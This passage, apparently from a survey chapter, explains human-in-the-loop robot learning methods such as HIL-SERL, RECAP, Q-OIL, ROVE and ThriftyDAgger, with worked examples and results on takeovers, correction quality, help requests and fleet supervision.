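The proposed remedy, PACT, identifies steps before a takeover where the robot's progress declined, as estimated by a model learned from the demonstrations. If the critic rates the robot's action above the operator's at the takeover, PACT lowers the values of those steps. It also pulls the policy towards the operator's action. Average success rose from 58 to 82.5 per cent, and success on the assembly task rose from 10 to 62.5 per cent.

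ReF-HIL also addresses the opposite error, a critic that undervalues good actions far from the goal. When the only reward comes at the end, value estimates spread back one step at a time, which is slow in a long task. ReF-HIL therefore trains a second critic mainly on successful human experience and uses its estimates as a minimum for the first critic's. It also lowers the values of up to ten robot actions before each takeover. It restricts the search for better actions to those close to what people did, a limit that Luo, Wang and colleagues call a fence. On the cable task, success fell from 95 to 46.7 per cent without the guidance on values. Removing the fence lowered success by 18 percentage points on that task but raised it slightly on the gear task.

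Within these limits, the policy can choose actions that differ from the human's. When the researchers penalised such differences on the cable task, the robot succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts after 70 minutes and still needed takeovers. Without the penalty, it succeeded in 90 per cent after the same time and needed none. Each version was trained only once, but the result fits the Berkeley team's explanation of why reinforcement learning beat imitation.

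## π*0.6: corrections in the training of a general robot model

HIL-SERL trains a small policy for a single task. The robotics company Physical Intelligence instead starts from a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" into robot movements. Its π0.6 model combines Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model of images and text, with an 860-million-parameter network that controls the arms 50 times a second.

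Small errors compound in a VLA that learns only from demonstrations, as they do in any cloned policy. According to Physical Intelligence's blog post on π\*0.6 (2025), getting such a robot to succeed half of the time isn't hard, but making it succeed every time is very hard. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, addressed this with RECAP (RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies), which trains the model further on its own attempts and on experts' corrections. They call the resulting model π\*0.6.

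### One round of RECAP

The developers first train the model and a separate value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The value function predicts from the camera images how much longer the robot needs to finish the task. The developers then follow these steps for each new task.

1. The developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task several hundred times. It makes some attempts alone. In others an expert watches and takes over by remote control when it makes a mistake.
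3. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. The value function trains on all the data for the task so far.
5. The software uses the value function to mark each of the robot's own actions as better than expected or not.
6. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input.
7. The new policy returns to step 2, now always with "Advantage: positive" as its input.

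With the extra input, the policy learns which actions go with which label, so it can learn from poor actions without repeating them. On the same T-shirt-folding data, this method achieved far more successes per hour than two established alternatives, PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) and a method that copied every action but gave better ones more weight.

In every round, the policy and the value function restart from their original pre-trained versions, which prevents drift. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting this way also worked best for language models. In the conference version of the paper, Amin and colleagues (2026) report that a round takes an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor. RECAP falls between the passive and the interactive loop because it collects a large batch, retrains and repeats, whereas HIL-SERL updates its policy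 while the robot works.

### From progress to a label

The reward is −1 for every step, with 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. In an attempt that is going well, the value V(o) of an observation o is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage compares the predictions before and after a stretch of N steps:

A = r(t) + … + r(t+N−1) + V(o(t+N)) − V(o(t))

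N is 50, which is one second of movement.

Suppose the robot reaches for the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee, and the value function predicts 3,000 more steps. One second (50 steps) later, the robot has a good grip and the prediction has fallen to 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it instead grips the portafilter at a bad angle and the prediction rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250. The bad grip gets a negative label, even though the robot won't have trouble until it tries to lock the portafilter into the machine. This works only if the value function has learned to recognise a bad grip from the images.

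The threshold for a positive label varies by task. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's attempts counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the first policy was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to about 10 per cent, so that the policy would imitate only the most efficient movements.

### Corrections always count as good

RECAP always gives the expert's actions during a takeover the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. It therefore treats corrections much as HG-DAgger does, whereas HIL-SERL's critic can rate an operator's clumsy movement poorly. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), another robot model trained with RECAP, follows the same rule.

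Amin and colleagues concede that experts do not always act well and that taking over disrupts the task. They expect corrections to fix large mistakes and help with exploration, and leave finer points such as speed to the robot's own practice. The assumption that a whole takeover is good looks more doubtful on humanoid robots, which are harder to steer. *ROVE*, which does not make this assumption, had a higher average success rate than RECAP on two humanoid tasks.

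As in HIL-SERL, a successful rescue can also cause the preceding mistake to look valuable. To guard against this, *ROVE* adds a failure penalty at the point where the operator has adjusted to the robot's position and starts to make progress.

### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two robot arms with simple grippers. To make a double espresso, the robot had to grind and tamp the coffee, lock the portafilter into a commercial machine, extract the shot and serve it, all within 200 seconds. The diverse laundry task covered eleven types of clothing, but the tests used a button-up shirt, one of the hardest. In the box task, the robot folded, labelled and stacked cardboard boxes in a factory setting. The number of initial demonstrations varied by task. The table shows what the team collected afterwards.

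| Task | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Double espresso | 414 | 429 |
| Diverse laundry | 450 | 287 |
| Boxes, in each of two rounds | 600 | 360 |
| T-shirts and shorts, in each of two rounds | 300 | 0 |

On espresso and diverse laundry, the final model completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the model that had learned only from demonstrations, and it failed about half as often. Success rates exceeded 90 per cent on every task except diverse laundry. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round and then doubled in the second.

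The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break, although the company's blog post describes a run from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which is 18 hours. In other long runs, it folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours and assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

These gains took far more human time than HIL-SERL's one to six hours per task. If every espresso attempt lasted the full 200 seconds, the 843 attempts would take 47 hours, with an expert ready to take over for 24 of those hours. People also had to label the attempts and reset the scene. But these tasks are much longer than HIL-SERL tasks such as pushing in a memory card, so the totals do not show which method uses human time better.

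### Corrections or practice?

The largest gains came on tasks where the robot had both corrections and autonomous practice. Amin and colleagues say that the relative value of the two depends on the task and that using both generally works best. But they published no results for using only one of the two on the espresso, diverse laundry or box tasks, so how much the corrections contributed to those gains is unknown.

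The T-shirt task gives the clearest evidence that practice helps. Two rounds of autonomous attempts, without any corrections, raised the number of items folded per hour by 50 per cent. The robot had become nearly as fast as the experts, who found it hard to correct. Practice can therefore speed up a policy that already succeeds most of the time, but a weaker policy might still need corrections to reach that success rate.

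In the 2026 version's reverse test on this task, a model trained on demonstrations and corrections, without the autonomous attempts, did worse than the full method. However, according to the 2025 appendix, the team used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, so the test may mostly compare autonomous attempts with demonstrations.

A similar problem affects an experiment on removing a single fault. The robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led it to fold the collar face down. After two rounds it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. According to the main text, this result came from autonomous practice alone, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections alongside about 1,000 autonomous ones.

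*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) separates the two stages more clearly. Its robots first learned from demonstrations and takeovers, then improved without new human actions. When an attempt failed, the software took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and found similar moments in successful attempts by any robot in the fleet. It then trained the shared policy more often on what those robots did next. With 96 robots, the success rate for packaging a phone rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent.

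So practice can improve a policy a lot once corrections have made it fairly good. The experiment does not show whether the same effort put into further corrections would have helped as much, or whether practice would have worked without the earlier corrections. People still had to label every attempt and reset every scene, and that work grows with the number of robots.

### Fast practice for the last millimetre

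RECAP retrains a model with billions of parameters, which is a slow way to improve one delicate movement. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, also at Physical Intelligence, leave the VLA unchanged during practice and train two small networks beside it. Beforehand, they teach an added network to compress the VLA's internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, the RL token. One of the small networks, the actor, receives this token and the movement ã that the VLA proposes, and learns to choose a movement a that maximises

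Q(s, a) − β·‖a − ã‖²

The other network is a critic, as in HIL-SERL. The second term penalises the actor for deviating from the VLA's proposal, so the actor does so only where the critic predicts a clear benefit. The software hides the proposal in half of the training examples, which stops the actor from simply copying it.

During a takeover, the software records the operator's movement in place of the VLA's proposal. The penalty pulls the actor towards that movement, but the critic can still rate a different one higher. This method assumes less about corrections than RECAP does, because it treats them as a starting point that the robot can improve on.

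During training, people label each attempt, take over if necessary, and decide when the VLA should hand control to the actor for the difficult part. The VLA can later learn from these decisions when to hand over control by itself. Each task also needed one to ten hours of demonstrations beforehand.

The method learned from 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data per task. Success at driving a tiny screw rose from 20 to 65 per cent, and the robot performed the hardest part of some tasks up to three times as fast. For plugging in an Ethernet cable, Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports a median of 66 steps, or 1.3 seconds, compared with 146 steps for human operators and 228 for the original model. The two-hour training session for that task produced 15 minutes of robot data, and resets and other overhead took up the rest.

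The Ethernet task also allows a comparison of two uses of the same takeovers. Fine-tuning the VLA to imitate them, as in DAgger, gave a similar success rate but a much smaller gain in speed. The original model was already reliable at this task, so the similar success rates are weak evidence about harder ones, but the difference in speed fits the pattern in HIL-SERL and RECAP. HIL-SERL itself failed to learn the task, though Xu and colleagues ran it at 50 actions a second instead of its usual ten, and without the limits on movement that normally narrow its search.

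### RECAP in a replica supermarket

In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted RECAP to a Unitree G1 humanoid that had to take bags of crisps from a box and put them on a shelf. They used GR00T N1.6, a publicly available VLA, and a single graphics processor, and skipped RECAP's large-scale pre-training. They began with 81 demonstrations, lasting about 51 minutes altogether, then collected 116 more attempts over two rounds, 41 of which succeeded. An operator intervened only when the robot was failing or behaving erratically, and they again gave every correction the positive label.

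| Stage | Success in 50 tests | Seconds per bag | Most bags in a row without a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning on demonstrations | 0% | – | 0 |
| Improved data and controls | 32% | 24.3 | 4 |
| First round of RECAP | 42% | 22.4 | 1 |
| Second round of RECAP | 22% | 21.1 | 1 |

Most of the progress came from careful engineering, including extra wrist cameras, better demonstrations and simpler hand control. The first round of RECAP added only five successes in 50 tests, which could easily be chance. Sala Sisó and colleagues suspect that the second round did worse because the robot's own attempts came to dominate the training data, reducing the share of more varied demonstrations. They recommend keeping that share fixed. A humanoid's view also shifts as it balances and turns, so it rarely sees the same situation twice, which makes the advantage estimates noisier.

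The number of bags in a row fell from four to one because the value function had learned that a bag on the shelf meant the task was complete. It therefore rated turning back to the box for the next bag as a step away from success. These movements got negative labels, and the policy stopped making them. The team now sends the robot back to its starting position with a separate command.

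## How people intervene: the 2026 Q-OIL study

RECAP treats everything an expert does during a takeover as good, while HIL-SERL uses a critic to evaluate those actions. The better choice depends on when people take over and how well they then act, which developers have mostly had to guess. Testing methods on people is slow because a person has to sit through every training run, and comparing six methods on two tasks with four trainers takes 48 runs. Most developers therefore test first on a simulated trainer.

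### Simulated trainers with flaws

The usual simulated trainer for comparisons always prefers the clip with the higher true return. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) thought this unrealistic and wrote five variants in *B-Pref*, each departing from the perfect trainer in one way.

| Trainer | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, so it is often wrong when the clips are close |
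| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour |
| Tying | Declares a tie when the returns are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of a clip, so a step ten steps before the end counts about a third as much as the last one |

PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method both learned well from the skipping and tying trainers. On a simulated four-legged robot, these trainers were more useful than the perfect one. Both methods often did badly with the noisy and mistaken trainers. Label smoothing, a common remedy for wrong labels, did not help.

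Lee and colleagues chose these flaws because they seemed plausible and did not measure how often people show them. Their simulated trainers also only answer questions, but a simulated trainer that takes over from the agent needs a rule for when to step in and a policy for what to do next. The simulated trainer in the RLIF experiments decided when to step in by comparing its own next action with the agent's, which assumes that people judge a robot one action at a time.

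### Eight people and 24 training runs

For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute recorded how people intervene while a simulated robot arm learns. Eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots each supervised the arm on three tasks: lifting an object, moving a can and fitting a square nut over a peg. The arm learned with HIL-SERL, and the participants took over with a SpaceMouse. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and a person controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

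The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task until it stopped improving, and used its value functions, V\* and Q\*, to judge every recorded step. The only reward comes at the end of a successful attempt, so V\* mainly reflects the time left until success. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 22 steps from success is worth about 0.80 and one 51 steps away about 0.60. Training reference policies is much harder on a real robot, which is one reason the study used simulation.

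### People step in when progress stalls

The robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good, compared with the best available action, as the actions people left alone. This suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions. Takeovers differed in the preceding steps, over which V\* had typically levelled off or fallen. This held for every participant.

According to the paper, participants took over when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers had instructed them to do so, the instructions may explain part of the result.

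Experiments at Yale University with a real robot arm support the idea that recent movement matters, but make the role of progress less clear. People watched the arm carry coloured shapes to matching holes and pushed it when they thought it needed correcting. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used data from 120 people to train a network to predict when the first push would come. A network given seven features of the movement predicted better than one given only the efficiency of the path. Removing distance to the goal from the seven features improved the predictions, except when the data included the very latest corrections. People seemed to pay more attention to whether the arm was moving directly and efficiently than to its distance from the goal. The arm followed smooth, pre-planned paths, so the experiments offer little evidence about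 how people react when a robot gets stuck.

The robot's success rate also affects when people step in. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 60 people on the same task. The arm's planned movements would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts for half of the participants and in 25 per cent for the other half.

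| Arm | Necessary corrections that people missed | Successful movements that people corrected anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Usually succeeds | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| Usually fails | 11.3% | 2.0% |

People also tended to correct the better arm earlier. The researchers had expected the opposite and suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. This is a problem for methods such as EIL that treat a lack of intervention as approval, because the robot is usually poor early in training. At the rate in the table, these methods would count about one failure in nine as acceptable. Trainers might also become stricter as a robot improves, which would keep the intervention rate up even as it learned. The experiment did not test this, because each arm's success rate stayed the same throughout.

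### Corrections are often poor

In the simulated tasks, the person's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, compared with about 50 per cent expected from random choice. Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated how long the task would take after each action. The remaining time after a corrective action averaged 3.16 times what it would have been after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in the demonstrations. One poor step rarely triples the remaining time unless the robot is nearly finished or drops something, so errors in the learned value function may have inflated both figures.

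Judging whole takeovers avoids some of this problem, because a person may have to back the robot away before making progress. But 30.1 per cent of takeovers left the robot further from success than when they began, and 83 per cent made slower progress than the reference policy would have.

How reliable people are varies within a task. Zhao and colleagues, who developed SiLRI, compared 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative knot on a hook. The operators moved consistently when picking up the knot but inconsistently in the parts that required precision. SiLRI therefore learns how much human actions vary in each state. It keeps the policy close to the average human action where people are consistent, and relies more on the critic elsewhere. On this task SiLRI reached 100 per cent success, while HG-DAgger's success rate dropped to 40 per cent during training as it imitated more poor corrections.

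Teegavarapu and colleagues also argue that people and robots often settle on different solutions. Someone might keep steering the gripper to the left side of an object while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right. Each correction may be sensible by itself, but copying it pulls the policy towards both grasps. As evidence, they report that the final policy's actions had higher values than the person's in the same states, although both succeeded in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of attempts. This difference in values would also be likely if people were aiming for the same grasp but performing it clumsily, so the case for different solutions is weaker than the case for poor corrections.

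### Simulating a trainer who watches progress

The researchers turned these observations into a new simulated trainer. At step t, it compares the current value with the value k steps earlier:

V\*(s at step t) − V\*(s at step t − k)

If the change is below a threshold δ, the trainer takes over with probability α, and otherwise with probability β. The researchers chose the window k and threshold δ that best predicted takeovers in the human data, and set α and β from how often people had taken over. This gave k = 9, δ = −0.158, α = 0.599 and β = 0.377.

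Suppose the arm was 22 steps from success nine steps ago, then dropped the can and is now 51 steps away. The value has fallen from 0.80 to 0.60, which is below the threshold, so the trainer takes over with a probability of about 60 per cent. If the arm has only hovered, the change is 0 and the probability is 38 per cent. The fitted model therefore predicts a higher chance of intervention when progress is lost, but not when it plateaus, although people also stepped in at plateaus.

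After taking control, the simulated trainer acts for a length of time drawn from the human data. Its actions come from a partly trained policy with a success rate of 50 to 70 per cent, so the corrections are imperfect too.

The model predicted takeovers better than a model that judges single actions, but still poorly. On held-out human data, it identified 61 per cent of takeover moments, compared with 45 per cent for the single-action model. Of the moments it flagged, 17.5 per cent were real takeovers, compared with 11 per cent for the single-action model.

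Developers mainly need a simulated trainer to show which learning method would work best with people. To test this, the researchers had four people supervise six methods on the lifting and can tasks: Q-OIL, Q-OIL without imitation, reinforcement learning with imitation of corrections, HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and RLIF. They then repeated the comparison with three simulated trainers and ranked the methods by final success. The ranking with the progress-based trainer matched the ranking with people. Random takeovers made HIL-SERL look better than it was with people, and the single-action trainer favoured HG-DAgger.

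The exact match is weak evidence that the simulation can replace people, although it is unlikely to be pure luck, since six methods can be ordered in 720 ways. A ranking ignores the size of the differences, and HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time allowed, so their order may mean little. If any reasonable simulation would sort the methods into two good, two middling and two poor ones, guessing the order within each pair would reproduce the full ranking one time in eight. Two of the six were also versions of the researchers' own method, and the human ranking came from only four people and two tasks.

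### A bonus for corrections and two critics

Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) treats a correction as worth trying but not necessarily good. It adds a small bonus b to the reward of every step a person controls. The policy then explores similar actions more often and learns from the task's reward whether they work.

With an ordinary critic, the bonus would spread backwards. The mistake that prompted a takeover leads to a rewarded correction, so the mistake would gain value too. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone and has the same target as HIL-SERL's critic, r + γ·Q_task(s′, a′). The optimistic critic has the target

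r + bonus + γ·Q_task(s′, a′)

The bonus is b during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The policy learns to choose actions to which the optimistic critic assigns high values. Both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic, so the bonus applies only to the corrected step.

Suppose the robot presses the plug against the plate in the first step, and the operator lifts it off in the second. Let γ be 0.9 and b be 0.1, and let the position after the lift be worth 0.50. Suppose also that the policy has already learned to lift the plug when it is stuck, and that moving straight towards the socket in the first step would have been worth 0.47.

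| Action | Task critic | Optimistic critic | One critic with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the plug off | 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Press it against the plate | 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

With one critic, pressing the plate is worth 0.495, so the robot presses it instead of moving straight towards the socket. With two critics, pressing is worth 0.405, and the robot moves towards the socket. It still learns to lift the plug whenever it gets stuck. RLIF, by contrast, penalises the step before a takeover and gives the correction no bonus.

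In simulation, Q-OIL performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. With a single critic, performance got worse as the bonus grew.

Q-OIL also imitates the corrected actions, but only weakly. The researchers expect the bonus to lose influence as takeovers become rarer, because corrected steps make up a shrinking share of the replay buffer. The decline can be slow in a short run, since a thousand corrected steps make up 20 per cent of a 5,000-step buffer and still 10 per cent of a 10,000-step buffer.

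### Success and effort

When the four people supervised the simulated arm, Q-OIL had the highest success rate of the six methods and needed fewer takeovers than the existing ones. One person also trained a real arm to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg, with up to 10,000 steps per task. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the alternatives, and it needed almost 30 per cent less human effort. HIL-SERL again learned little in the time allowed, but the robot in the original HIL-SERL study took 32,000 steps to learn to insert a memory card. These experiments show that Q-OIL learns faster, but they do not show which method would do better in a longer run.

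The two-armed robot started with a VLA fine-tuned on 25 demonstrations per task. The VLA then stayed fixed while a small network learned to adjust the robot's movements. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch open a backpack's side pocket and put the bottle in. In the other, it had to take a test tube of coffee beans from a rack and pour the beans into a beaker. The comparison method also combined reinforcement learning with imitation of corrections, but gave no bonus.

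| Task | Success without bonus | Success with Q-OIL | Intervention rate without bonus | Intervention rate with Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put bottle in backpack | 0% | 50% | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Pour coffee beans | 30% | 70% | 23.8% | 10.7% |

Both methods did considerably better than the original VLA on the first part of each task (picking up the bottle or handing over the tube), so the bonus mattered most in the harder part that followed. The backpack result comes from 30 tests per method, but the coffee result comes from only ten, so the difference between three successes and seven could be chance.

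Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest trainers. In simulation, when a perfect policy supplied the corrections, most methods reached high success rates and HG-DAgger was competitive. A developer who tests only with a perfect simulated trainer could therefore miss Q-OIL's benefit.

### ROVE: hesitation at the start of a humanoid takeover

Taking over a humanoid is especially awkward. In *ROVE*, from XPENG Robotics and three universities, a supervisor pauses the robot when it is about to fail. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment then matches the robot's pose as closely as possible before taking control. Even skilled operators hesitate at first or pull the hand back. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

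ROVE also trains the value function to be optimistic. Suppose half the recorded attempts from a near-failure position have a return of −100 and half have a return of −600. An ordinary value function predicts the average, −350. ROVE penalises estimates that are too low more heavily than estimates that are too high. If the penalty is nine times as heavy, the prediction becomes −150. A slow recovery with a return of −300 is better than the average but worse than this estimate, so its actions will tend to get a negative label. The policy then learns mainly from the better recoveries. The value function doesn't need to know the robot's actions, so ROVE also trains it on videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands.

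Over three rounds of attempts and takeovers, the success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent for erasing marks from a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 per cent for putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied the operators' hesitation along with their recoveries, did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations.

Where the boundary between adaptation and recovery is placed may also matter. When the researchers put the failure penalty at the start of the takeover instead of the end of the adaptation stage, with the other settings held constant, success on the whiteboard fell from 65 to 50 per cent. That is a difference of three successes in 20 tests, so it is only suggestive.

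### OHP-RL: a takeover as a comparison

*OHP-RL* assumes less about the correction. At each step of a takeover, the software stores the person's action and the one the robot had proposed, and treats the person's action as the preferred one. An extra term in training moves the policy towards the preferred action and away from the rejected one.

A learned gate, β(s), sets the strength of this term in each state. During training, its target in states where a person took over is

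σ(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's current action))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the critic rates the two actions equally, the target is 0.5. If it rates the person's action 0.6 higher, the target is about 0.65, and if 0.6 lower, about 0.35. The only reward is 1 for success, so values stay roughly between 0 and 1 and the target between 0.27 and 0.73. The gate can therefore weaken a poor correction but not ignore it. Where nobody has intervened, training pushes the gate towards 0.

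The researchers compared the methods on a real arm. The table shows success without human help.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

On the bell task, success fell to 76 per cent when the gate was fixed at 0.5, and to 34 per cent when the policy learned from the comparisons without reinforcement learning.

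They then repeated the sandbag task with deliberately coarse corrections, where the operator moved the arm away from danger but not closer to a good path. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66 to 30 per cent, while OHP-RL's fell from 68 to 52. SiLRI imitates corrections wherever people act consistently, so it copies an operator who always retreats to safety, even though those retreats don't show the robot how to finish the task.

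## Robots that decide when to ask, and software that replaces the trainer

In HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and most other takeover methods so far, a person decides when the robot needs help and so has to watch it all the time. The intervention rate does not include this watching time. If the robot asks for help instead, the person can do other work between requests or look after several robots. In some newer systems, software supplies most of the corrections.

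### Two reasons to ask

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, give the robot two reasons to ask for help: the situation is new, or success looks unlikely.

They measure novelty by the disagreement among five neural networks trained on different samples of the human data, much as Kelly and colleagues measured uncertainty in HG-DAgger.

Novelty alone misses familiar situations where a small error ruins the attempt, such as fitting a ring over a peg. The software therefore also measures risk as 1 − Q, where Q is a learned action value that estimates the robot's chance of reaching the goal from its current state, with later success counting for slightly less.

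The supervisor sets a budget instead of choosing thresholds by hand. With a budget of 1 per cent, the software sets each threshold at the level that only 1 per cent of the robot's past states exceed, and asks for help when either score goes above its threshold. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to theirs and the risk has fallen below its median. This strict rule makes takeovers long but rare, which suits people who lose time whenever they switch tasks. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the supervisor as

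burden = number of takeovers × (switching time + actions per takeover)

The first test of ThriftyDAgger used one person and one simulated robot that had to put a ring over a peg. ThriftyDAgger's final policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 tests, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Over 10,000 steps, the person took over 84 times with ThriftyDAgger and 124 times with HG-DAgger. But the person supplied 4,153 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 1,705 with HG-DAgger, which are intervention rates of 42 and 17 per cent. By the formula, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch is more work for the person than about 61 actions. The extra actions may also explain part of ThriftyDAgger's better result. On a block-stacking task, the two methods performed about equally well, with 52 and 56 successes.

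The formula doesn't include the burden of watching robots, but the user study shows it. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With the methods in which robots ask for help, participants played a card-matching memory game until a chime called them to a robot. With HG-DAgger, they had no game and watched all three robots. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are older methods in which the robot asks for help when it predicts that a person would act differently.

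| Method | Takeovers | Robot successes | Pairs of cards found | Seconds in control | Seconds in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – | 533 | 793 |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 | 448 | 613 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 | 415 | 610 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 | 365 | 626 |

People spent about 260 seconds of the session not controlling a robot with both HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger. They spent that time watching the robots with HG-DAgger, while ThriftyDAgger left them free to play a card game, in which they found 33 pairs. The robots also succeeded more often with ThriftyDAgger, probably because three robots are hard to watch at once. SafeDAgger's robots asked for help so often that participants became frustrated and made little progress in the game. The study counted successes with human help, so it does not show which method taught the robots most.

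### Asking when help is likely to work

Asking for help benefits a robot in trouble only if the person can improve its situation. Measures of novelty and risk don't account for this. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (November 2026), Jiang, Paris and colleagues trained a robot to take this into account. Their robot explores unknown terrain, and at each moment it either carries on or asks its supervisor for a waypoint, a spot on the map to head for.

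The software learns this choice by reinforcement learning from recorded and simulated missions. The robot gains 1 point for exploring new ground and loses 1 for failing to. It gains 6 to 11 points for a request that brings useful help, depending on how much new ground it then covers, and loses 1 for a request that brings useless help. The same network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after human help. In use, the robot asked for help mostly when the network predicted little progress alone, and in those cases it asked more often when the network predicted that help would work.

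Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot in three ten-minute sessions while also checking photographs of objects it had detected. In one session the robot never asked. In another it followed a fixed rule, asking whenever it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or found no new ground in 10 seconds.

| Measure | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
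| Area explored, square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Fewer, better-timed requests therefore helped both the robot and the person. Participants did not trust the robot more, perhaps because a fixed rule is easier to understand. The robot learned only when to ask, and its navigation stayed the same, so human help solved the immediate problem without making it less likely to recur.

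### How many robots one person can serve

Suppose each robot works for nine minutes on average before it needs help, and helping takes one minute, including the time to switch. One robot then keeps a person busy 10 per cent of the time. Ten robots would fill all of the person's time only if none ever had to wait, but requests come at random, so some robots wait while the person helps another. A standard queueing model gives these averages.

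| Robots | Robots working | Robots waiting or receiving help | Time the person is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 48% |
| 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 8.8 | 6.2 | 98% |

One person can keep at most nine robots working, however many the owner adds. Learning can raise this limit. If corrections improve the policy until each robot works for 18 minutes between requests, an average of 9.1 of the ten robots are working and the person is busy only half the time.

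Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, combine output and effort in one number, the return on human effort. For N robots and M people it is

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping)

This is roughly the average reward per robot divided by the average helping time per person. If each working robot in the example finishes 20 tasks an hour, worth 1 point each, ten robots finish about 150 tasks an hour while the person helps for 50 minutes. That gives (1/10) × 150/51, or about 0.29. After the improvement, they finish 182 tasks with 30 minutes of help. Output rises by only a fifth, but the return on human effort roughly doubles. The measure doesn't count time spent waiting for a request, which is reasonable if the person has other work to do but misleading if they have to sit by the controls.

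At every step, Fleet-DAgger gives each robot a priority score and assigns free people to the robots with the highest scores. In the version that Hoque and colleagues recommend, robots that have failed and need a physical reset come first, then those with the most uncertain policies, then those most at risk of failing. At the start of training, however, failed robots have to wait, because correcting a working robot improves the policy that the whole fleet shares, while resetting a failed one only lets a poor policy fail again.

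In simulation, 100 robots learned to walk on two legs, walk on four or turn a cube in one hand, with ten trained programs standing in for human supervisors. The recommended version had a return on human effort up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. Hoque and colleagues then ran the learned policies without further corrections. On the two-legged task, the recommended version led to 771 successes and random help to 746. On the cube task, random help did better, with 7,360 successes against 6,033. Policies cloned from a similar amount of ordinary demonstration data had 0 successes on the two-legged task and 70 on the cube task. So how well the robots learned depended far more on getting help during their own attempts than on which robots got it.

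They also varied the number of supervisors. With one supervisor for 100 robots, the walking robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them. Ten supervisors gave the best return on human effort in the walking tasks, and going from 25 to 50 supervisors hardly changed the number of successes.

The advantage was smaller in a trial where two of the researchers supervised four real robot arms pushing blocks. People sometimes chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which made the policy look uncertain and request help it did not need. The method also assumes that a supervisor can switch to another robot and understand its situation instantly, so its figures for robots per person are optimistic.

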